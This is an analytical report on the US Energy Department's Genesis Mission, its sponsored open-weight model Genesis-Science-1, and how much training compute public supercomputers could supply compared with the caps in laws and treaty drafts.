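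Much of the idea survived the change of administration in 2025. That July's budget law, Public Law 119-21, has a section on AI models for science. Under it, the department planned a consortium with private partners to prepare the laboratories' data and develop "self-improving" models from it, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*. The law also requires the department to make these models available to the scientific community. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the law provided $150 million for this work, mainly for cleaning and preprocessing data. Another $115 million went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency.

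In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and put the Energy Department in charge. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The order calls for a national platform that uses federal datasets to "train scientific foundation models" and to create AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. A foundation model is any large model that others can adapt, so the term covers both general language models and specialized models of subjects such as materials.

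The order requires the platform to include national laboratory supercomputers and cloud systems "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference", according to provisions quoted by Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. Training large models is therefore an official purpose of the same platform that runs the simulations. The order also directs the energy secretary to identify existing computing resources, including those of companies, but Lockwood points out that it does not direct him to buy new ones.

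### The first $320 million

In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, most of it for national laboratories. Four laboratories share $40 million to build the American Science Cloud, and Argonne received $30 million to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. Lockwood lists another $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running software programme for scientific supercomputing, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment.

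Lockwood concludes that the department was relabelling money it would have spent anyway. Zhang's reporting partly supports him, since the awards appear to combine new projects with planned ones and some of the competitions had opened in 2024. The case for calling ModCon new is stronger, because it closely matches the consortium in the 2025 budget law, but it received less than a tenth of the total.

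The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computers, instruments and datasets so that scientists at one site can use resources at the others. The Department of Energy (2026) describes it as an environment for linking resources rather than a set of centralised servers. According to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, scientists can use it to run simulations and to train and deploy large models. Argonne contributes the service through which its researchers already used AuroraGPT and about 30 other models.

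ModCon develops the shared tools. Rick Stevens directs ModCon and also leads the AuroraGPT project. Ian Foster, his deputy on AuroraGPT, runs ModCon's agent software team. Other teams work on data, evaluation, safety and models that combine text with other kinds of data. The consortium includes all 17 laboratories along with companies and universities, according to another presentation by the Department of Energy (2026).

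One team works on self-improving models, a term the department uses loosely but that could alarm people worried about AI systems that build their own successors. ALCF lists "continuous learning systems" among ModCon's capabilities, which suggests models that engineers keep updating as experiments produce new data. But "self-improving" could also describe a system that chooses its own training data or improves its own code, so a drafter could not tell from the name alone whether a project does either.

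Training models on the laboratories' data could also expose sensitive or proprietary material. In its request for information on the consortium, the Department of Energy (2025) asked how to anonymise data or use privacy-preserving training methods so that models could learn from such material. Singh and colleagues found on Frontier that a model can memorise text it has seen several times, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

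ModCon began with small "seed" projects. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes one that uses AI to adapt and optimise scientific programs. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *ModCon Projects* lists six projects in which that laboratory takes part. ModCon and the American Science Cloud released their first joint resources in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. For example, a researcher can ask a coding assistant to check a program for safety problems, and the assistant follows the laboratories' instructions. The package makes existing models more useful to scientists but does not include a new model.

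### Tuned models, domain models and general models

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, covers several activities that a compute cap would affect very differently.

One approach is to fine-tune companies' frontier models for the department and the NNSA, using laboratory data or examples of laboratory work. The laboratories' agents run on what the fact sheet calls the best reasoning models from American industry, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the NNSA is concentrating on classified AI, and a laboratory would presumably have to use its own secure computers to tune a model on classified data.

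Reflection AI, an American start-up, has agreed to supply the Energy Department with models that the department can customise for its own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection will also use the department's computers as its models are deployed across Genesis projects. This could mean only running the models for scientists or also training them, and the two uses would need different permissions under a compute cap. When the deal became public in May 2026, Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model, so the department had chosen a supplier before outsiders could test the product.

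The laboratories and their partners also build domain models. Some are surrogates, which learn from many simulations to predict the result of a new one much faster than running it. Others learn from measurements. The University of California San Diego, for example, leads a project to make a database of RNA structures five times as large and train models on it. The aim is to help biologists engineer resilient crops and useful microbes. A model trained on RNA structures cannot write an essay or break into a computer, so it would be fairly easy to describe in an exemption.

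Finally, the department has begun to sponsor new general models with open weights, starting with Genesis-Science-1.

Scientists will use these models together. An agent built on a tuned frontier model can propose a material, call a surrogate to predict its properties and then start a full simulation to check the prediction. A cap that exempted only the domain models would not restrict the surrogates, but it could limit the general model that calls them. The laboratory's ability to tune a stronger model would depend on whether the cap counts the company's original training compute as well as the compute used for tuning.

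### Genesis-Science-1

The department and Arcee AI, a small company in San Francisco, announced Genesis-Science-1 in July 2026. Arcee started in 2023 by adapting other developers' models and later decided to train its own. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company built all its 2025 models for about $20 million, including salaries, data and computing. The largest, Trinity Large, is a sparse model with 400 billion parameters. In September 2026 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion.

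Mark McQuade, Arcee AI's chief executive, says he wants to catch up with Chinese open-weight models and thinks the United States "kind of dropped the ball on open source". The company's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) praises several Chinese developers but argues that an institution with sensitive work should care who trained its model and under which country's laws. European developers had made a similar argument, often about American companies.

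In its announcement of 23 July, Arcee AI (2026) describes a model for long computing tasks in science. For example, a researcher may inherit old Fortran code, a simulation that stopped halfway and conflicting logs, and must decide which results to trust and what to run next. Arcee plans to train the model in "workbenches", copies of such situations that contain the code, data, tools and partial results. The first subjects include modernising old programs, analysing experiments, running series of simulations, materials science and energy systems.

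The finished model will run inside a controlled system that limits it to approved tools and records its prompts, tool calls, code changes and conclusions so that another researcher can check the work. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing resources, and the model will not get general access to the department's systems. But these controls apply only to the laboratory's installation. Anyone else who downloads the weights can run the model without them, and according to the announcement, each institution must design and enforce its own controls.

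### What the laboratories contribute

Arcee handles the compute, training data, training and release. Scientists at the laboratories supply reviewed materials, define research tasks, design evaluations and judge whether the results are sound. These materials may include experimental data, outputs and logs from supercomputer simulations, and research software.

On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) made the project part of the Genesis Open Models Initiative, with Genesis-Science-1 as the initiative's first model. The department also asked other organisations to offer open-weight models of "transparent provenance" and invited teams to adapt the models to particular fields. Argonne hosts the website where universities, companies, laboratories and non-profit organisations can apply to contribute. The table gives the dates from the department's version of the call, which allowed eight more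 days for the first track than Arcee's original version.

| Track | Material sought | Apply by | Deliver by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Scientific text, code, documentation, structured collections | 14 August | 28 August |
| Post-training | Worked examples, complete workflows, reinforcement-learning tasks, tests | 25 August | 14 September |

The call requests rubrics and verifiers to score the model's attempts at reinforcement-learning tasks. Rubrics tell a grader what a good answer contains, and verifiers are programs that check an answer automatically. For a task about old Fortran code, a verifier might compile the model's repaired version and compare its output with a result that scientists already trust. Such tasks are scarce because the specialists who can write them are busy, and the tasks may be the most valuable thing the laboratories can offer. Data from failed simulations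 is also useful, since most public training text shows only successful work.

Applicants describe their material without sending it, name experts who can support it and propose terms of use. According to the Department of Energy (2026), applications then pass through five gates. The first four check whether the material suits the model's scientific aims, what rights and handling rules apply to it, whether experts and tests are ready to support it, and whether it can be integrated technically. The fifth is the final selection. The department governs the process with advice from universities, laboratories and industry. Contributors keep ownership of what they share and can test the model early.

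None of the gates is explicitly about whether a contribution would make the model more dangerous. The gate for rights and handling may cover some of this, and laboratory materials must first pass the department's own release review, which decides whether they are fit to leave the department. That review would be harder for this project, because many harmless documents could together teach a model a skill that a reader could not learn from any one of them.

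The dates also left little time for the laboratories to shape the model. Selected contributors had to deliver their data within two weeks of the first application deadline. In July Arcee promised a release "later this year", so data that arrived at the end of August had at most four months to affect the model. Further deadlines follow every three months, but they will probably matter more for later models in the series.

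Arcee has also said that it is building Genesis-Science-1 on its next generation of Trinity models. If so, most of the pretraining probably goes into a general base model that Arcee also wants for its ordinary customers, and the scientific material is added late in pretraining and in post-training. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, described Genesis-Science-1 as "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories" in the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. The laboratories' work may be what distinguishes the model, but it is unlikely to make up much of the training data.

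### Whose computers train it

Arcee states that it "has secured the compute", and the joint announcement also makes Arcee responsible for obtaining it. Both texts invite other companies to offer additional capacity, but neither names the provider or mentions a laboratory supercomputer. Genesis-Science-1 therefore appears to be a government-sponsored model that a company trains on computers outside the laboratories.

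Arcee calls the model "trillion-parameter-class", but the joint announcement and the department's pages don't mention that size. The phrase recalls early reports about AuroraGPT, but total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute if the model is sparse. Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The Decoder reports that Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. That is about a fifth of the compute used to train the larger Apertus model.

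Other AI models generated more than eight trillion of those tokens, mostly by rewriting web text. As with EuroLLM-22B, the compute formula does not count what those models contributed.

The next table shows how much compute it would take to train a trillion-parameter model if Arcee again used 17 trillion tokens. One row assumes the same share of active parameters as in Trinity Large. Another assumes the share in Meta's Muse Spark Open. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta released this open-weight model in October 2026 with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active.

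| Design of a trillion-parameter model | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, like Trinity Large | 33 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Sparse, like Muse Spark Open | 51 billion | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| Dense | 1,000 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Given Arcee's history, Genesis-Science-1 is much more likely to be sparse than dense. A sparse design would take less compute to train than the larger Apertus model, which was trained on a public machine, but it would still exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP several times over.

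A shortage of public computing therefore doesn't convincingly explain why Arcee went elsewhere. One of the largest typical INCITE awards on Aurora, about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cover the lower estimate but not the higher one. Timing is a better explanation, because INCITE awards computing time once a year and Arcee promised a finished model within months. NVIDIA also presents Arcee as a customer, and Aurora's Intel chips would have required the kind of porting work that had slowed AuroraGPT.

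This arrangement is harder to write an exemption for than Poro or Apertus. A clause limited to public machines would not cover Genesis-Science-1, even though the Energy Department sponsors it and government scientists help build it. If the clause instead covered any model a science agency sponsors, a company with private investors could train above the cap and keep the experience, and probably a base model it could sell.

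Arcee had not announced a release by late November 2026, and there was no sign of one in early December. The technical report it has promised should settle how many active parameters the model has, how much text it was trained on and where it was trained.

### Awards for "Super Intelligence"

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (October 2026) listed 12 larger projects, together worth $159 million, and six smaller ones. They brought the first-year total to 297 Genesis projects. The department presented them as work on "Super Intelligence for science", a label that usually refers to AI far more capable than any person.

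The projects are more specific. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is leading work to build a digital twin of its fusion device, a simulation that engineers can use to plan the device's operation. MIT combines AI with calculations of fundamental particles, the University of Washington works on enzyme design, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a shared system for designing and running particle accelerators. Some of these teams may well use a company's general model as an assistant, but their stated aims each concern a single field. The name Genesis-Science-1 also suggests a specialised tool, but that model is meant to write code and plan long tasks in many fields. Labels like these don't help decide what a cap should exempt.

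The awards also mix public and private institutions. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include an industry partner. Among the 278 awards announced that summer, companies took part more often than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations. An exemption for public scientific institutions would cover only some members of many of these teams.

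### Industry's $2.5 billion and the dispute in Congress

Companies have promised the Genesis Mission more than the Energy Department has announced for its projects. Commitments stood at more than $800 million in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from 11 partners. Wilkinson reports that Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70% of the total. Anthropic and Google also contributed. By late November the figure was $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

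The companies are mostly offering computing time, access to models and tokens (here, prepaid use of a model) rather than cash. They set the prices themselves, so a billion dollars in credits may cost them much less than that. Free access to a company's model also gives a laboratory less reason to train its own, and scientists who build their tools around that model may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

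Public money is more contested. The executive order provided none. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. While Congress negotiated, the laboratories kept operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

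Part of the dispute is about what the mission displaces. Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, welcomed it in December 2025 but warned that the administration's other decisions would harm it. The administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science, ended billions of dollars in grants and dismissed scientists. Lockwood believes that the $293 million round used money taken from other research programmes, whose scientists then had to compete to get it back.

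In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. Gil also told FedScoop that funding limits the mission and that it needs Congress to succeed. Both sides could be partly right, because money can stay in the same office and support the same scientists but come with a new requirement to use AI or bring in a company. A physicist whose old project lost its grant would probably call that a diversion, though the department would not.

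### Should national laboratories train their own general models?

The department argues for open models mainly because they give laboratories more control. In its account of Genesis-Science-1, the department says a laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers, keep the same version for years, adapt it to a special field and avoid depending on a company's online service. If a company changes or withdraws a model, a scientist may be unable to reproduce an analysis that relied on it. Laboratories with classified data have an even stronger reason to keep the model in their own buildings.

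Misha Laskin, the chief executive of Reflection, which sells open models, told Axios that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model" and compared it to rocket science without permission to take the rocket apart. That claim is too strong, because a chemist can test a molecule from a closed model without knowing how the model produced it. The department's own agents run on companies' frontier models, and its partners include OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models private. Laskin's comparison holds for researchers who study the models themselves, because they need the weights and often the training data.

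But the need for control is a reason to have a model's weights, and a laboratory can usually get those without training a model itself. It could download Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most powerful open-weight model from an American company, and continue training it on laboratory data. Before that release, Arcee had more reason to say that American institutions had few capable American models to choose from. Meta and others may stop releasing open-weight models, but those already released would remain usable.

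A scientist who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or repeated a published answer from its training text has to search that text, and having the weights is not enough. The promised release of Genesis-Science-1 includes the weights, a technical report and public examples of the workbenches, but the full training text is not listed. The Allen Institute published the full training text for OLMo, and outsiders can reconstruct it for Apertus. For this purpose, a model that the laboratories trained themselves, or one from a fully open developer, would be better than the model the department is sponsoring.

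Training a model also teaches staff skills that they would not learn by downloading one. Argonne's staff learned from AuroraGPT how to prepare scientific papers for training, keep a long run stable and evaluate the result. The government may want people with these skills when it has to check a company's claims about its models, or when a supplier fails. But they can stay in practice without building a frontier model. AuroraGPT-7B took about a sixteenth of Trinity Large's compute and still exposed its builders to most of the practical problems.

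The strongest reason to rely on companies is the quality of their models. AuroraGPT-7B entered a service that already offered larger models trained with far more compute, and the best public European models trail companies' models on most tests. A laboratory that spends a year catching up with last year's models has used machine time and staff on something it could have had for free. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, submitted after the department requested information, argues that fine-tuned language and reasoning models are the best foundation for scientific models. The think tank also wants models to access scientific data through an interface, so that they can look up measurements as needed instead of memorising them in training.

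Gil makes a similar case based on scale. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports his view that the promised acceleration depends on access to the largest technology companies' AI supercomputers. He has also spoken of AI models working 100 to 10,000 times as fast as traditional systems. Gains of that size probably come from surrogates that replace slow simulations, and laboratories can train many of those themselves because they own the simulations. His figures are a good argument for domain models but have almost no bearing on who should train a general one.

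Cost alone does not rule out laboratory training. Arcee spent about $20 million on its whole 2025 range of models, which is less than ModCon's first award. Having a small team with one goal helped keep Arcee's costs down, and its models were well below the frontier. A laboratory could probably afford to train a Trinity-sized model from time to time, but it would have trouble replacing it every few months as companies do.

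On balance, companies have the better case for building general models, as long as they keep publishing weights or let laboratories run their models on secure computers. The laboratories have data, simulations and scientists who can tell a sound result from a plausible one, and they can use all three to tune models and build domain models. Pretraining a general model makes sense for them when they are researching training itself, which needs many moderate runs and complete records. An exemption written for those needs would have to let laboratories tune very capable models, but it could still limit how much new pretraining they do. The department's scientists would lose little from that limit today, but they would lose much more if the same cap stopped companies from training the models that the laboratories now plan to build on.

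## How much training public machines could do at the end of 2026

Most public models have used only a small part of the machine they were trained on. Poro ran on 512 of LUMI's 11,912 accelerators, about 4%, and the Intel team's models ran on about 2% of Aurora. Apertus used up to 38% of Alps. The machines could therefore train much larger models if their owners gave a single project all the time it wanted. Anyone drafting a scientific exemption from a compute cap has to consider both that capacity and the smaller share that the centres normally grant.

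### The machines

Owners tend to advertise a machine's AI speed in the number format that gives the highest figure. JUPITER's roughly 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 23.7 exaFLOP/s. Slides from the Jülich centre in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) give more than 40 exaFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's figure of more than 90, reported in heise's *Jupiter Booster*, is also for 8-bit numbers but assumes matrices with many zeros. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles a chip's rated speed, and skipping the zeros doubles it again. Public teams have mostly trained with 16-bit numbers and ordinary matrices, so the table below uses the peak speed for those.

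The published speed of the planned American machines needs a larger correction. The Energy Department plans to install two Argonne systems, Equinox and Solstice, that use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports up to 2,200 exaFLOP/s for the pair, but says the figure almost certainly refers to 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. The total works out to 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is Nvidia's rating for 4-bit arithmetic on matrices with many zeros. The 16-bit speed on ordinary matrices is an eighth of that, or 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

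The table's figure for Aurora starts from the machine's 64-bit peak, which HotHardware gives as 1,980 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Aurora's Intel chips can do 16 times as many operations per second at 16 bits.

| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (10^18 FLOP/s) | Status in December 2026 | Owner or funder | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 4.6 | in use | EuroHPC and 11 countries | CSC |
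| Alps | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10.6 | in use | ETH Zurich | CSCS |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 23.7 | in use | EuroHPC and German governments | Jülich |
| Frontier | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 14.6 | in use | Energy Department | Oak Ridge |
| Aurora | about 64,000 Intel Ponte Vecchio | 32 | in use | Energy Department | Argonne |
| Lux | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | 10 | in use since November | Energy Department and AMD | Oak Ridge |
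| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25 | planned | Energy Department with partners | Argonne |
| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250 | planned, no date | not settled | Argonne |
| Discovery | AMD MI430X, number not public | unknown | planned for 2028 | Energy Department | Oak Ridge |

Lux is the newest machine in use. OLCF lists more than 4,000 accelerators, and TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates about 4,030 from the published speeds. In November 2026 Lux entered the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed, in 14th place. Its score was about a sixth of Frontier's, but its 16-bit peak is about 70% of Frontier's. The TOP500 is the ranking that governments and newspapers usually quote, but it is a poor guide to which machines could train a large language model.

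Discovery, Frontier's successor, is due to arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029, according to Converge Digest's *HPE to build Discovery supercomputer and Lux AI cluster for ORNL*.

Equinox is late. In October 2025 the department expected it in the first half of 2026, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages" during 2026, and there was no sign of a delivery in early December.

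Solstice is much less certain. The department gave neither a cost nor a delivery date, and the agreement between Oracle and the Department of Energy is non-binding. Lockwood finds it unclear who will pay for the machine or where it will stand. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how to build and finance an AI centre with about 100,000 GPUs on its site. Nvidia has agreed to supply chips as an anchor partner, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). The scale, site and supplier match Solstice, so this is probably the same project in a new form.

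The laboratory wants private investors to pay for most of the centre. It puts their share at $6 billion or more in the first 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), and it asked which organisations might reserve capacity there. A company that had paid for part of the machine would presumably want to use it, so Solstice could be partly a commercial data centre on a national laboratory's land.

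### One model for 90 days

Suppose that Jülich stopped all other work on JUPITER and trained one model for 90 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the sum would be:

24,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s

90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.8 × 10^6 seconds

9.6 × 10^18 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The run would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one published treaty draft, after about 104,000 seconds, or 29 hours.

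The figure of 24,000 chips is rounded up by only 2%. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists 4,801,344 cores, and each GH200 counts as 204 of them (72 in its processor and 132 in its GPU), which makes 23,536 chips. The assumed speed, 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak, is more optimistic, since the Apertus team reached 31% on the same kind of chip. At 31%, JUPITER would deliver 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and pass 10^24 after 39 hours.

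With 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a team could train a dense model with about 790 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Training the trillion-parameter model that the press once expected from Argonne on 20 trillion tokens would take 145 days on JUPITER, and about the same time on Aurora at 30% of its peak.

The next table assumes 30% utilisation on every machine. Its last column shows the 90-day total divided by the training compute of the larger Apertus model, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

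| Machine | FLOP in 90 days | Hours to reach 10^24 FLOP | Number of Apertus-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 1.1 × 10^25 | 203 | 1.7 |
| Alps | 2.5 × 10^25 | 87 | 4 |
| JUPITER | 5.5 × 10^25 | 39 | 9 |
| Frontier | 3.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 5 |
| Aurora | 7.4 × 10^25 | 29 | 12 |
| Lux | 2.3 × 10^25 | 93 | 4 |
| Equinox (planned) | 5.8 × 10^25 | 37 | 9 |
| Solstice (planned) | 5.8 × 10^26 | 4 | 93 |

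The assumption of 30% of peak is generous for some of the older machines. Utilisation on Frontier fell to 22% in the largest of Singh's tests, which used less than half the machine. At that rate, Frontier's 90-day total would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody knows how well a months-long run on a whole public machine would go, because none of the Finnish, Swiss, Spanish or American teams used more than half of one. The assumption may be too low for the Blackwell machines, since Nvidia's test on 12,288 similar GB300 chips sustained about 40% more throughput per chip than the assumption would give.

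Even so, these errors are small compared with the gap between the estimates and the 10^24 FLOP limit. LUMI, the slowest machine in the table, could reach that limit in about a week and a half at 25% utilisation.

Much smaller public machines will soon be able to do the same over a few months. IT-Online's *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (2026) describes systems in development, including Mimer in Sweden, which will have only 400 GPUs. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, those GPUs would pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and reach 2.3 × 10^24, the amount used to train ALIA-40B, in 90 days. The Italian machine IT4LIA, with more than 8,000 GPUs, could do about twenty times as much.

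Argonne also has a new machine, Tara, with 2,688 GH200 chips, according to DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*. The laboratory uses it to run trained models for its scientists and for agents that help plan and carry out experiments. If Argonne switched it to training, it could supply 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, almost exactly the compute used to train the larger Apertus model. An exemption for machines that only run models would therefore cover hardware that can also train large ones.

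### What an allocation permits

Scientists never get a machine on these terms. OpenEuroLLM's one-year grant on LUMI, for example, was 1.5 million GPU-hours. Billing rules published by LUMI count four nodes running for 24 hours as 384 GPU-hours, so one GPU-hour pays for a whole MI250X. At 30% utilisation, the grant gives:

1.5 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.15 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

All of LUMI would do that much work in just over five days. The grant is a seventeenth of what the machine could deliver in 90 days.

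Part of the reason is the queue. Kronberg (2024), in *LUMI architecture*, reminds new users that hundreds of people share the machine and that nobody else can use the chips one job has reserved. To start a job on the whole machine, the scheduling software has to keep chips idle as smaller jobs finish, until every chip is free. The disruption is tolerable for a one-hour test, but a 90-day run would leave the other users without a machine for that whole period.

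Many countries also share control over who uses LUMI. Eleven states and EuroHPC paid for it, according to EXCELLERAT, a European centre that supports engineering software. Each state distributes its own share of the time, and EuroHPC distributes the rest through scientific review. LUMI does not set aside hardware for any partner. A country that wanted the whole machine for three months would have to persuade the others to give up their time.

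Competition from other sciences also makes this harder. INCITE turned down almost half of the proposals it received for 2026, and training a language model on all of Frontier for 90 days would use a quarter of the machine's time for the year. INCITE's reviewers would have to choose that one model over dozens of projects in fusion, climate and materials. Allocations usually last a year or less, so a team whose run fails near the end may have to apply again and wait.

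Maintenance is a smaller obstacle. LUMI's availability target is 97% (LUMI, 2025), which allows almost three days of downtime in 90. A team that saves checkpoints can resume training after each stoppage.

These limits keep scientists well below what the machines can do but still allow training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. At 30% utilisation, a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, near the low end of a typical INCITE award. The largest typical award would yield 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On JUPITER, which has faster chips, a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 230,000 node-hours, about an eighth of the most that EuroHPC grants a project through Regular Access.

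Lux differs even more from the usual system. OLCF plans to distribute 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what the machine would supply running nonstop. Half goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for sale to public and private customers, who can keep their work proprietary, though AMD will use some of that half for its own development and testing. Customers can run jobs of any size, but OLCF warns that the largest jobs may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs because other services occupy some nodes.

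The smallest purchase on Lux is 175,000 node-hours over six months. OLCF gives the example of using this as 3,200 GPUs for 18 days. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ALIA-40B took. The minimum purchase is therefore enough to train a model well above the treaty draft's limit. An exemption for Lux as a scientific instrument would also cover these buyers, unless it distinguished between the two halves of the machine's time.

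Owners can also change their allocation rules. LUMI keeps a "director's share" for urgent computing, and CSCS gave the Apertus team more than a third of Alps because Swiss institutions wanted the model. A government that considered a national language model urgent could probably reserve most of a machine to train it, though the scientists who lost computing time would object.

### Compared with companies

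Anyone can calculate the training compute of the largest open models. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula. JUPITER or Aurora could match that in 90 days, and Frontier would come close.

For closed models, training compute has to be estimated from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Alps, JUPITER, Frontier, Aurora and Lux could each supply that in 90 days. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July of that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The six machines now in use could together supply only 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, even if one model could be trained on all of them at once.

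The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not disclose model size or the amount of training, so there are no comparable published estimates. The comparison therefore stops more than a year before the end of 2026, and the real gap is probably wider because companies have kept buying chips since then.

Comparing chips gives much the same result. The six public machines in use have a combined peak 16-bit speed equal to that of about 96,000 Nvidia H100s. In 2025, xAI alone had about 200,000 GPUs, mostly H100s, at its Memphis site.

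Solstice would change this, because it would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than that company had in 2025. It could match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in less than 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts Solstice's power at 200 megawatts, while JUPITER drew just under 16 megawatts in its TOP500 test. A cap based on the public machines of 2026 could be badly out of date once Argonne finds investors for Solstice.

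### Equal compute, unequal models

A model trained on JUPITER with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for GPT-4, could still be worse than models that companies trained with less compute. The 90 days would also have to cover other computing besides the final training run. If the final run took the same share of the computing as BLOOM's did, as estimated from emissions, it would last about 33 days and use 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

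The supply of text limits how a team can spend the compute. A 70-billion-parameter model like Apertus would have to train on almost 180 trillion tokens to use up 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twelve times as many tokens as the Swiss team used. A team with that much compute would have to repeat its text many times, generate more with other models, or train a much larger model, which is harder to train and costs more to run afterwards. Companies can license private text and collect data from millions of users, while the Swiss team removed text whenever a website objected.

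Better methods could partly make up for this. A team starting in 2026 can use everything published since GPT-4, including the Apertus recipe, so the same compute should produce a better model than it did in 2023. But companies keep many of their methods private, and a public team has fewer chances to find its own. A company that trains a new model every few months can also use the next one to correct a poor choice, such as the learning rate that Apertus's developers came to doubt.

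Experienced staff matter for the same reason. They can find a slow file system or a faulty driver before it wastes weeks of machine time, but a centre cannot allocate experienced staff along with the GPU-hours. Arcee's example suggests a public project may not need hundreds of people, but it does need some who have done such a run before.

EuroLLM-22B outscores the larger Apertus, which suggests that post-training can make as much difference as the pretraining budget. Public teams can improve their post-training without another huge allocation of computing time, so the scores of today's public models probably understate what an experienced team could achieve with JUPITER.

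## What laws and treaty drafts say about research, 2023 to 2026

JUPITER could train a model with 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. The laws in force in Europe and the United States would allow Jülich to do this, though it would have some duties if it published the model. Two treaty drafts would forbid the run, and neither exempts public laboratories. Other proposals set the limit up to a thousand times higher. The effect on science also depends on whom the rules cover and when, because some of these texts bind only companies and others apply only once a developer releases a model.

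### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model and report the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to train it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No public model came near 10^26, which is about 16 times the compute of the larger Apertus. But the order set a second threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because such a model might help someone design a dangerous virus. JUPITER could reach that threshold in about four hours. So the threshold a public laboratory was most likely to cross applied to domain models, which otherwise look like the easiest models to exempt as science.

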